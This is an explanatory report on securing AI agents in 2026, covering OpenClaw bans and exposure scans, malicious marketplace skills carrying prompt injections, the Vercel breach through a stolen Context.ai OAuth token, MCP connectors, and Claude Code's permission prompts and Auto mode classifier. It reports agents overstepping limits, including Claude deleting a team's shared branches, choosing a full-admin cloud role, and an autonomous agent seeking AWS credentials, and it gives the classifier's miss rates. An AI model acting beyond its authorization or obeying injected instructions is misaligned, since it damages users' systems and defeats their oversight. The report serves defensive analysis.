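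On January 29, an employee at Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, posted about OpenClaw in a channel for sharing new technology. The company's president quickly replied that OpenClaw was strictly banned. Chief executive Guy Pistone feared that an agent on a developer's machine could access the company's cloud services and clients' credit card information.

A week later, Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team advised limiting who could give OpenClaw orders and putting a password on its control panel if it was online. The team also warned that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to investigate and said Valere would give up on OpenClaw if the company couldn't secure it in a reasonable time.

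In the report quoted by Slashdot, a Meta executive said he had warned his team that anyone who ran OpenClaw on their usual work laptop could be fired. He spoke anonymously and only about his own team, so his account is weaker evidence of employer restrictions than a company-wide ban would be.

Employers that already had a list of permitted programs could also rely on it to block OpenClaw. The options differ mainly in what they cover:

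| Response | What it can control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on work devices | Company laptops, if someone checks them | A home computer or rented server logged in to a work account |
| Ban that includes work accounts | The same, plus company data reached from home, if staff obey | Staff who connect an account anyway |
| List of permitted programs | Most unlisted software on managed computers | Personal devices, and programs that run inside a permitted one |
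| Isolated test machine | Damage to other computers and accounts | Any data or logins that the testers add |
| Fixed period of investigation | How long the question stays open | Use outside the test, and later versions |

Companies find it harder to enforce a list of permitted programs on developers. Developers can install OpenClaw with npm, and it runs inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A company that writes JavaScript has to permit Node.js, so its list may not stop OpenClaw.

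Banning OpenClaw from work devices does not stop employees from running it on their own computers. From there, it can still reach company data through a work account, so Grad's notice addressed the risk better than an order about laptops would have. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Hacker News, lists several routes: an OAuth grant, a password saved in a browser that the agent controls, or an access key. An employer can close some of these in the account's settings, for instance by refusing logins from unknown devices. But it has to do this separately for each service, and it can only do so for services it knows about.

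Running an agent on an isolated machine limits the harm it can do, but also what the company can learn from it. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security firm Sophos recommended the strictest form of isolation, a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. This is sensible for finding flaws, but a company can't tell whether an agent would be worth having in an office if it has no access to anyone's email. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) called this the fundamental tension in such systems, since more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

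OpenClaw also changes quickly, which complicates a 60-day investigation. Rudolph counts 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 slowed the pace. At that rate, about 28 releases would come out during Valere's investigation.

All these accounts come from executives describing their own orders, so they don't show how many employees obeyed. A security executive told Fortune that there was little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about OpenClaw.

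### Counting instances on the open internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a browser-based control panel that can normally be opened only from the computer running the gateway. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server may want to open the panel from another computer, and may expose it to the whole internet to do so. Security companies regularly scan the internet for exposed panels, and their counts vary widely.

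Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that exposed instances rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on January 31. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any that already used the OpenClaw name. Most of the control panels it found required a token, a kind of password, for access.

SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, searched more broadly in early February, looking for the project's icons and for related security certificates and domain names. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure as 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had several instances. SecurityScorecard's live count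 soon passed 135,000, according to The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

On March 31 the security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys's data and found 63,070 instances that had responded to a recent scan. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. People may well have secured their installations after the warnings, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures come from different companies' scans, though both companies identified the software in broadly similar ways. The March search also covered only four ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, so it would have missed a control panel on the standard web port.

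Li and colleagues cite a much higher figure of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March, but they also give more than 500,000 as the number of instances running worldwide. Both figures can be right only if nearly every installation was exposed, which is unlikely for a program that by default accepts connections only from its own computer. They put monthly active users at more than 3 million, but the scans can't confirm this because they can't detect a normal installation on a laptop.

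### Exposed, vulnerable or just out of date

A stranger can't necessarily take over an exposed control panel. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances (32%) as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine. News reports also gave the vulnerable or exploitable share as 63%, while SecurityScorecard's own post gives 35.4%. The reports don't explain the difference, but the higher figure may include other kinds of flaw, and the live count was changing.

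Critics also disagreed about who was to blame. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's finding that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere unless someone restricted it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, part of a community guide to OpenClaw, checked this against the code and found that a normal installation accepted connections only from the same computer and would not start on a wider network without a token or password. But the settings supplied for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, opened the panel to the local network.

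Censys also describes the default as local, so the community check seems right about the program as of February. Older versions may have been looser, according to the check, and 78% of the exposed instances still had control panels from before the final name change. The developers had fixed the main flaws SecurityScorecard cited, but many users with exposed instances had chosen both to run OpenClaw on a public server and not to update it.

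None of the scans shows how many instances belonged to employees or had access to an employer's data. CyberDesserts points out that a company could scan its own internet addresses and miss an agent that has work credentials but runs on an employee's personal cloud account.

### China's notices and subsidies

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Bloomberg story in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, relies on anonymous sources, and two of the authorities concerned did not immediately answer questions.

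Some notices barred employees of state-run banks and agencies from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval before installing it. Several organizations had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal.

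These measures went further than the Meta executive's order because they covered some personal phones. An organization can block a service on its own network, but staff can still reach it on their phones through mobile data. The instruction to report existing installations was more useful for finding out what staff had already installed, provided they were willing to disclose it.

Other authorities gave advice on safer use. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database that recommended running the latest official version, giving it as few permissions as possible and keeping its activity logs on. They also warned that connecting messaging apps, which is the main way people use OpenClaw, could give it too much power over a user's files.

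At the same time, local governments were offering money to companies that built on OpenClaw. The Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, and others, including the city of Wuxi, made similar offers. Tencent and Alibaba released their own versions, which users could install with one click.

The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the notices were about data held by state bodies, while the subsidies were for private companies developing products. A startup in Shenzhen could take the subsidy without using a state bank's computers, though it would have trouble selling its product to that bank. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, said that regulators usually respond very quickly to emerging technologies but that OpenClaw's adoption was still outpacing them.

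There is little evidence about whether anyone complied with the notices. The closest is the CyberDesserts search, made about three weeks after they became public, which found that the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half of all exposed instances. Commercial use had clearly continued, but the notices hadn't forbidden it. Such a scan wouldn't normally detect an office computer in a state bank, so it can't show whether banks complied. The number of installations that agencies and banks reported and removed would be a useful measure, but those figures don't seem to be public.

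### Skills that anyone can publish

Users can extend OpenClaw with *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which describes a task and tells the agent how to do it. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) gives the example of a skill for summarizing spreadsheet data. When the agent uses a skill, it reads the instructions and may run the scripts, which then have the same access as the agent.

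People share skills through ClawHub, an online marketplace that resembles a package registry. In its early months, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). A malicious skill could contain harmful code, as a package can, or just harmful instructions in plain English, which a reviewer who checks only the code would miss.

The security firm Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills in late January and February and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. By February 5, another group of researchers had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Many of these skills stole passwords and access keys. The twelve accounts looked like other new publishers, so ClawHub could not have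 identified them in advance by checking who they were.

Later audits reported very different rates of malicious or risky skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious based on their behavior. Li and colleagues cite an assessment that found prompt injections in 36% of ClawHub's skills. The first study required proof of harmful behavior, while the second looked for risky content. Li and colleagues caution that the 36% isn't directly comparable with Koi's 12%, but still conclude that the risk was growing faster than the marketplace's governance was improving. That conclusion would need repeated counts using the same definition.

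*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills in a saved copy of ClawHub, all confirmed by hand. The researchers did not have time to review everything their tool flagged, so there may be more. They also counted copies of the same skill separately, so the number of distinct attacks may be lower than 76.

ClawHub now shows each skill's version history, number of downloads and a summary of security scans. Some marketplaces also hide suspicious skills. But automated scanners don't always agree, and *ClawHub Security Signals* studies skills on which three kinds of scan gave conflicting results. Approving OpenClaw therefore does little to determine what it will do unless the employer also decides which skills staff can add.

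### Version 2.0 and the sandbox

The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. According to Rudolph, 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time. The new version was easier to install and let several people work with the same agent. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) also lists features a company would want, such as roles with different permissions, approval controls and a record of who asked for what.

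Franzen compared OpenClaw with NanoClaw, an alternative that runs the agent in an isolated container, and found that OpenClaw increasingly had the same protections, "but not necessarily by default". The Register was harsher, objecting that the sandbox for untrusted code was off unless the user turned it on and that OpenClaw didn't encrypt stored passwords and keys. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw accessible to more people without making it secure by default.

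Commands and file changes run directly on the host machine when the sandbox is off, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. In its documentation, the project defends leaving the sandbox off by default, describing OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. It tells companies that they have to set up stricter controls themselves, and provides one command that shows which restrictions are in force and another that checks for weak settings.

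The defense makes sense for the operator, since people who install an assistant to organize their files would be frustrated if it couldn't open them. But a trusted operator can still receive an email from someone untrustworthy, and the sandbox is partly for that case. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted content, independent action, add-ons and privileged access. A sandbox wouldn't prevent prompt injection, but it could limit which files and programs a tricked agent can reach.

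The defense also fits version 2.0 less well than earlier versions, because 2.0 encourages teams to share an agent. OpenClaw advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials. A small team may not need that separation, but a company with hundreds of staff and contractors probably does.

Asking the user before each command would be another protection, but the project's default is unclear. The community check in February listed human confirmation as the default for running tools. According to the project's later documentation, commands run on the host "without prompts". Either the default changed or the check was mistaken. Either way, a company that relied on the February description would have been wrong about which actions needed approval.

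### Corporate use in autumn 2026

Most IT departments still seem to reject OpenClaw. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that most organizations ban agents like it by default and that deployment remains limited. Lin is announcing the project's own edition meant to solve this problem and so had a reason to emphasize the bans, but a project doesn't usually exaggerate how few companies want its product. Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka*, a Slovenian report, also describes IT departments banning it in large numbers. No survey seems to count these bans or the employees who ignore them.

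OpenClaw Enterprise adds central management, stricter separation between users and a record of what agents did. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation, and the software company Red Hat and the chipmaker NVIDIA helped develop it. In September, Lin recommended it only for internal pilots, which Red Hat and OpenAI were already running. Version 1.0 was due later in the year. OpenAI gave its OpenClaw agents full access to its code, and one employee described an agent that could find a fault, write a fix and merge it. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator, so its confidence is weak evidence of how an ordinary company would manage.

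Microsoft also tested OpenClaw. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared the program to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on it. Li and colleagues found that as of April OpenClaw had no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Counting customers could miss some users, though, because OpenClaw is free and a company can use it without telling the project.

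Companies that want a similar agent with tighter limits have many options. Li and colleagues counted more than 50 derivatives and imitations within three months of the January surge. NanoClaw's developers started the project in January. Tencent's ClawPro adds single sign-on and lets administrators give people different permissions. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a fixed policy on files and network connections. If the agent tries to contact an address the policy doesn't allow, NemoClaw blocks the request until the operator approves it.

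NemoClaw therefore lets the operator make a decision that OpenClaw leaves to the agent and its user. But its default list already includes ClawHub, npm and Telegram, so an employer that doesn't want staff to add skills or give the agent orders through a messaging app has to change the list.

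## The Vercel breach: an AI tool connected to a company account

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, announced that an attacker had entered its internal systems and read some customers' credentials. The attacker got in through Context.ai, a startup that makes AI agents for office work. At least one Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to a company Google account by clicking "allow". Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so there was no purchase or contract to prompt a review.

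### What a click on "allow" does

OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the result as "limited access" for an outside application. Suppose someone wants an AI tool to turn notes in Google Drive into a presentation. Google describes the steps for a web application:

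1. The tool sends the user's browser to a Google page that lists the permissions it wants, called *scopes*. One scope might cover reading files and another sending email.
2. The user logs in if necessary and clicks "allow".
3. Google issues a code, which the tool exchanges for an *access token* and usually a *refresh token*.
4. The tool attaches the access token to each request. Google checks the token and its scopes and doesn't ask for a password.
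5. When the access token expires, often after an hour, the tool uses the refresh token to get another one. The user doesn't have to log in again.

The refresh token therefore determines how long the tool keeps its access. OAuth 2.0 sets no time limit on refresh tokens and describes them only as "typically long-lasting" (Watson, 2025, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*). Signing out of Google doesn't end the tool's access. Access does end if the user revokes it or the token goes unused for six months, among other events, according to *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), but a tool that checks a user's files every night never reaches the six-month limit. Changing the password cancels tokens for some products, including email, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Users and company administrators can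 also revoke an app's access at any time, as Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains, but they have to know that something is wrong.

A thief who copies a working access token can use it just as the tool would. Two-factor login doesn't help, because the user has already logged in. To renew the token, the thief usually also needs the tool's own secret, which is often stored on the same servers as the token.

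### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, which people could sign up for on their own. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product.

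Context.ai learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down its servers didn't cancel the stolen tokens. One token gave access to the Google account of a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work address and granted "Allow All" permissions.

According to the latest version of Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's office software for companies, and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Vercel has not published exactly how the attacker got from Google into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, credentials found in email or Drive, or another connected tool.

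An *environment variable* is a setting that a program reads when someone builds or runs it. Some are harmless, such as a web address, but others are database passwords or keys to a payment service. Variables stayed readable unless Vercel's customers marked them "sensitive", after which nobody could read their values back. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Vercel had found no evidence that the attacker accessed values marked sensitive.

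Trend Micro writes that Vercel stored the unmarked variables unencrypted. But SANS (2026), a security training organization, quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying the company encrypted all of them. Vercel's bulletin also says the attacker decrypted the values. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't help much if the system will decrypt a value for anyone with the right login.

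Vercel first notified a "limited subset" of customers, later found a small number of additional affected accounts, and hasn't published a total. A typical project has 10 to 30 environment variables, according to Trend Micro, and each exposed password or key could give access to another system. Customers had to replace these secrets and then redeploy their projects, since older deployments kept using the old values. Stolen keys would still work elsewhere even if a customer deleted the project. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, six months after announcing it.

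### What is still disputed

The intruder may have entered Context.ai through an employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that the computer was infected in February with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login tokens. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock calls this origin "highly probable", partly because it had no record of another such infection at Context.ai. Hudson Rock sells monitoring for stolen credentials, so it benefits from this explanation. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It's Not Involved* (2026) notes that Context.ai had not confirmed it.

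Accounts also differ on how the employee connected to Context.ai. The security company OX Security says the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension, while Context.ai says the employee signed up for the Office Suite. The Google app identifier that Vercel published differs from the one The Hacker News gives for the extension. This difference fits Context.ai's version better, though the employee could have used both products.

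Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, offered the data for $2 million. Hudson Rock attributed the attack to the group, which denied any role. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* thought the seller was probably "an imposter".

Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the attacker moved fast and knew the company's systems well. Trend Micro notes that ordinary scripts could explain some of the speed. Vercel's bulletin mentions the attacker's speed and knowledge but still does not mention AI.

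It is also unclear when the stolen credentials began to circulate. A customer said OpenAI warned him on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that a key he kept only at Vercel had leaked. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) reports that Rauch later said the attacker had also been active outside Context.ai, with signs of malware spreading to computers in search of keys to Vercel accounts. The customer's key might have leaked through that malware instead.

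### Who could have prevented it

CyberScoop reported that each company at least partly blamed the other. The attack depended on several failures, and fixing any one of them would have prevented some of the harm.

The employee could have refused the permissions or used a personal account with no company data. But an assistant that works across several applications needs access to those applications, and a user can't easily judge how well a startup protects its tokens. Google advises developers to request each permission only when the app needs it, such as calendar access when the user clicks to add an event. A product designed that way might have held a token much less useful to an attacker.

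Vercel's administrators could have blocked the grant regardless of what the employee clicked. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" it. Context.ai had a motive to say so, but it's hard to see how the token could have worked otherwise. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss these settings. A written rule telling employees to request a review would have been weaker protection, because it works only when they ask.

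Context.ai lost the tokens and did not realize it for weeks. Better security at Context.ai would have protected the most organizations, since Vercel thought the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organizations. But Vercel had no contract through which it could demand better security.

Vercel's default setting for environment variables determined how much damage the attacker could do once inside. The company already offered a protected option, announced in *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, but developers had to choose it for each variable. If a developer remembers nine times out of ten, the chance of protecting all 20 secrets in a project is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

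Trend Micro considers this default the most consequential part of the breach, which seems right. Vercel could have blocked Context.ai and still lost an employee's login some other way. In 2023, an attacker used malware on an employee's device to steal a login token for CircleCI, a service for building and testing software, and then stole customers' secrets there. A safer default would limit the damage in either case. Vercel's customers had also never dealt with Context.ai, so they had no chance to refuse it access.

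### What Vercel changed

Vercel changed the default for new variables within days. Its release notes from about April 20 say the command-line tool would mark them as sensitive unless the developer opted out. This covered variables for live sites and previews, but development variables stayed readable. Like AWS's lock on new storage buckets, the new default protected developers who had never thought about the setting. Customers still had to find and replace secrets in their existing variables.

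By late August, Vercel had replaced the sensitive setting with two types of variable, Config and Secret. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* recommends Config for values developers may need to read later and Secret for passwords, keys and tokens. Variables already marked sensitive became Secrets automatically, and Secrets now work in development too. Having to choose a type makes a secret harder to overlook, but a hurried developer can still pick the wrong one.

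Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* announces that the company has also deprecated a team policy that let employers make every new variable for live sites and previews sensitive. The policy hid harmless settings too, which developers might want to check. Its replacement requires live sites to use different secret values from other environments. This limits what someone can do with a key stolen from a test site, but doesn't stop a developer from storing a live password as Config.

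### How far this is a case about agents

The attacker used a stolen token and didn't need a model to misunderstand an instruction or follow a malicious email. There is no evidence that an agent acted autonomously in the breach. SANS's editors called it "a classic supply chain attack", and the same thing could have happened with a calendar app that held the same permissions. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) still classifies it as an AI incident because the attacker got in through an AI tool. That is reasonable for an incident database, but it doesn't make the breach evidence that agents behave dangerously.

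The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent tried to obtain AWS credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

The Vercel case shows why agents make stolen tokens more valuable. Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of the security company Nudge Security, told The Hacker News that the attack needed no new AI technique. He thought agents made the problem worse because their suppliers, often young companies without mature security programs, collect many OAuth grants with broad permissions. Nudge Security sells tools for monitoring such grants, but his reasoning holds up, because an agent that works in someone's email, files and calendar needs access to all three.

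A permission prompt would not have stopped the attacker, because someone with a stolen token can send requests to Google without going through the model or the harness.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Companies now face the same question with *connectors*, which link an agent to outside services. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to agents as tools.

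Suppose an engineer wants a coding agent to read bug reports in the company's issue tracker. The engineer adds the address of the tracker's MCP server to the harness, a browser page opens, and the engineer clicks "allow". The harness receives a token and adds the server's tools to the list it sends the model. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness sends the request with the token, and the server carries it out on the engineer's behalf. MCP authorization builds on OAuth, so an employer has to ask the same questions about this token as about any other OAuth token: what it permits, who stores it, and who will revoke it when the engineer leaves.

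A company other than the tracker's maker may run the MCP server. That company may then hold a second token, for the tracker itself, much as Context.ai's product depended on tokens for Google. MCP requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them, so a thief can't use one server's token at another, but can still use it at the server it was issued for.

Connectors are also vulnerable to prompt injection, though it played no part in the Vercel breach. Hidden instructions in a bug report could lead the model to misuse a valid token. A permission prompt can help prevent this. Giving the token fewer permissions helps against both prompt injection and theft, because neither the agent nor a thief can delete bug reports with a token that only allows reading them.

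### What administrators can restrict

As of late 2026, a company that uses Google Workspace can prevent a grant like the one at Vercel. In the admin console, administrators can see which outside apps staff have connected, and block or limit each one. They can also block all unreviewed apps, or let those apps receive only the basic details needed to log in. Either setting would have denied Context.ai access to the employee's files and email. But staff must then wait for every useful new app to be approved, in the same review queue as other software.

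Administrators can also limit the damage from apps they have already allowed. Trend Micro recommends treating each app as a supplier, checking that its permissions match a business need, and revoking any that staff haven't used for 90 days. Google says administrators can set a period of 1 to 24 hours after which the token of an app that requests access to Google Cloud stops working until the user logs in again. This suits a tool that someone uses at a desk, but it would interrupt an agent that works overnight.

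Business plans for AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT let an administrator choose which connectors staff may use. But these controls don't apply to an employee's personal account with the same supplier. If the company has allowed the supplier's app in Google Workspace, the employee may be able to connect work files to that personal account, because Google generally checks which app is requesting access, not which subscription the employee has.

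Some connectors never appear in the Workspace console. A developer can run an MCP server on a laptop and give it an access key for a database, with no OAuth grant and no "allow" page. To cut off that connector, an administrator has to find the key in the database's settings and revoke it.

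## Claude Code: who approves what the agent does

In early 2026, Claude Code still asked its user by default before it changed a file or ran a shell command. Users who found the prompts tedious could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported in February that people with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them without manual approval, and that the share was over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Auto mode was not yet available to customers, so people who stopped approving commands themselves generally had no automatic check to replace their review.

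More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A *turn* is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

### Why approvals fall and interruptions rise

People who trust an agent more also stop it more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a developer asks Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude starts deleting branches from the team's shared server. A developer with prompts on can refuse the command, but one with auto-approval on can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore increase even if experienced users were no more watchful than beginners.

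That effect probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose experience makes no difference in itself, and people interrupt a share m of turns when prompts are on and a share a when they are off. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5% for new users, and
0.6m + 0.4a = 9% for experienced ones,

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. People would have to interrupt every fifth turn under auto-approval, which seems too high. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic's 20% and 40% are shares of sessions and the interruptions are shares of turns. Still, it supports Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users also watch more actively and have a better sense of when to step in.

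The most experienced users in the study were unusually heavy users. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users in SWE-chat pushed back after about 46% of prompts, mostly by correcting Claude once it had finished.

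Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and doesn't require approving every action. A developer who sees that Claude has spent twenty minutes on the wrong approach can stop it and undo the changes, but can't intervene in time if Claude takes a second to delete something that nobody can restore. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined on its API appeared irreversible, but at that rate a job with 250 actions would include two on average, and someone or something has to check those before Claude takes them.

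### Approval fatigue

After dozens of harmless permission prompts, many people click "approve" without looking, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. In its article on how it built Auto mode, the company said that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. Anthropic therefore compares prompts with plans, which Claude can present for approval before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the reject button is labeled "No, keep planning", and many of those users probably wanted a better plan and saw nothing dangerous in the first one.

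The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, so the user approved almost everything in advance. Claude Code still asked for approval by default, but many developers had opted out of at least some prompts, and their employers may not have known.

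### How Auto mode decides

In Auto mode, the classifier model replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which Claude Code handles an action, leaving aside some exceptions:

1. It looks for a rule set by the user or the organization. A rule can allow the action, refuse it, or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, it lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder.
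3. It sends other actions, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier would block the deletion of the team's branches because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To clear such a block, the developer has to name the action and exactly what it affects. In another case, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

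The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive justification from Claude can't affect the result. In the version Anthropic first described, a fast filter flagged anything that might be risky, including 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. A slower review of the flagged actions then cut false alarms to 0.4%.

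The slower review also let more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorized, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that Auto mode was an improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

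### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Few people review every command carefully, so for the August announcement Anthropic compared the classifier with what people do in practice. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command did not run in either case.

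The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Out of 100 such commands, people would stop about 14 and the check about 89. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
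| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the check would have made little difference here. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped about 90% of the dangerous commands. The testers also became less careful with time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

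There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is this large in ordinary work. Anthropic designed the study, wanted to make Auto mode the default, and benefits when customers leave Claude running for longer. The testers were paid to get through a session and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so a developer looking at a command that would wipe their own database would surely be more careful. The inserted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes, because they were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the task. The classifier is known to be weaker at catching actions that look like something the user requested.

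Even so, it's hard to explain the whole gap. If developers were four times as careful with their own projects, they would stop about 54 of the 100 commands, still far below the check's 89. They would have to be six and a half times as careful to match it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions.

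These sessions involved people's own projects, unlike those in the experiment. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of Auto mode sessions, they would flag 100 and 300 out of 10,000 sessions of each kind. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 Auto mode sessions, and Auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real flagging rates, which could just as easily be equal or lower for Auto mode.

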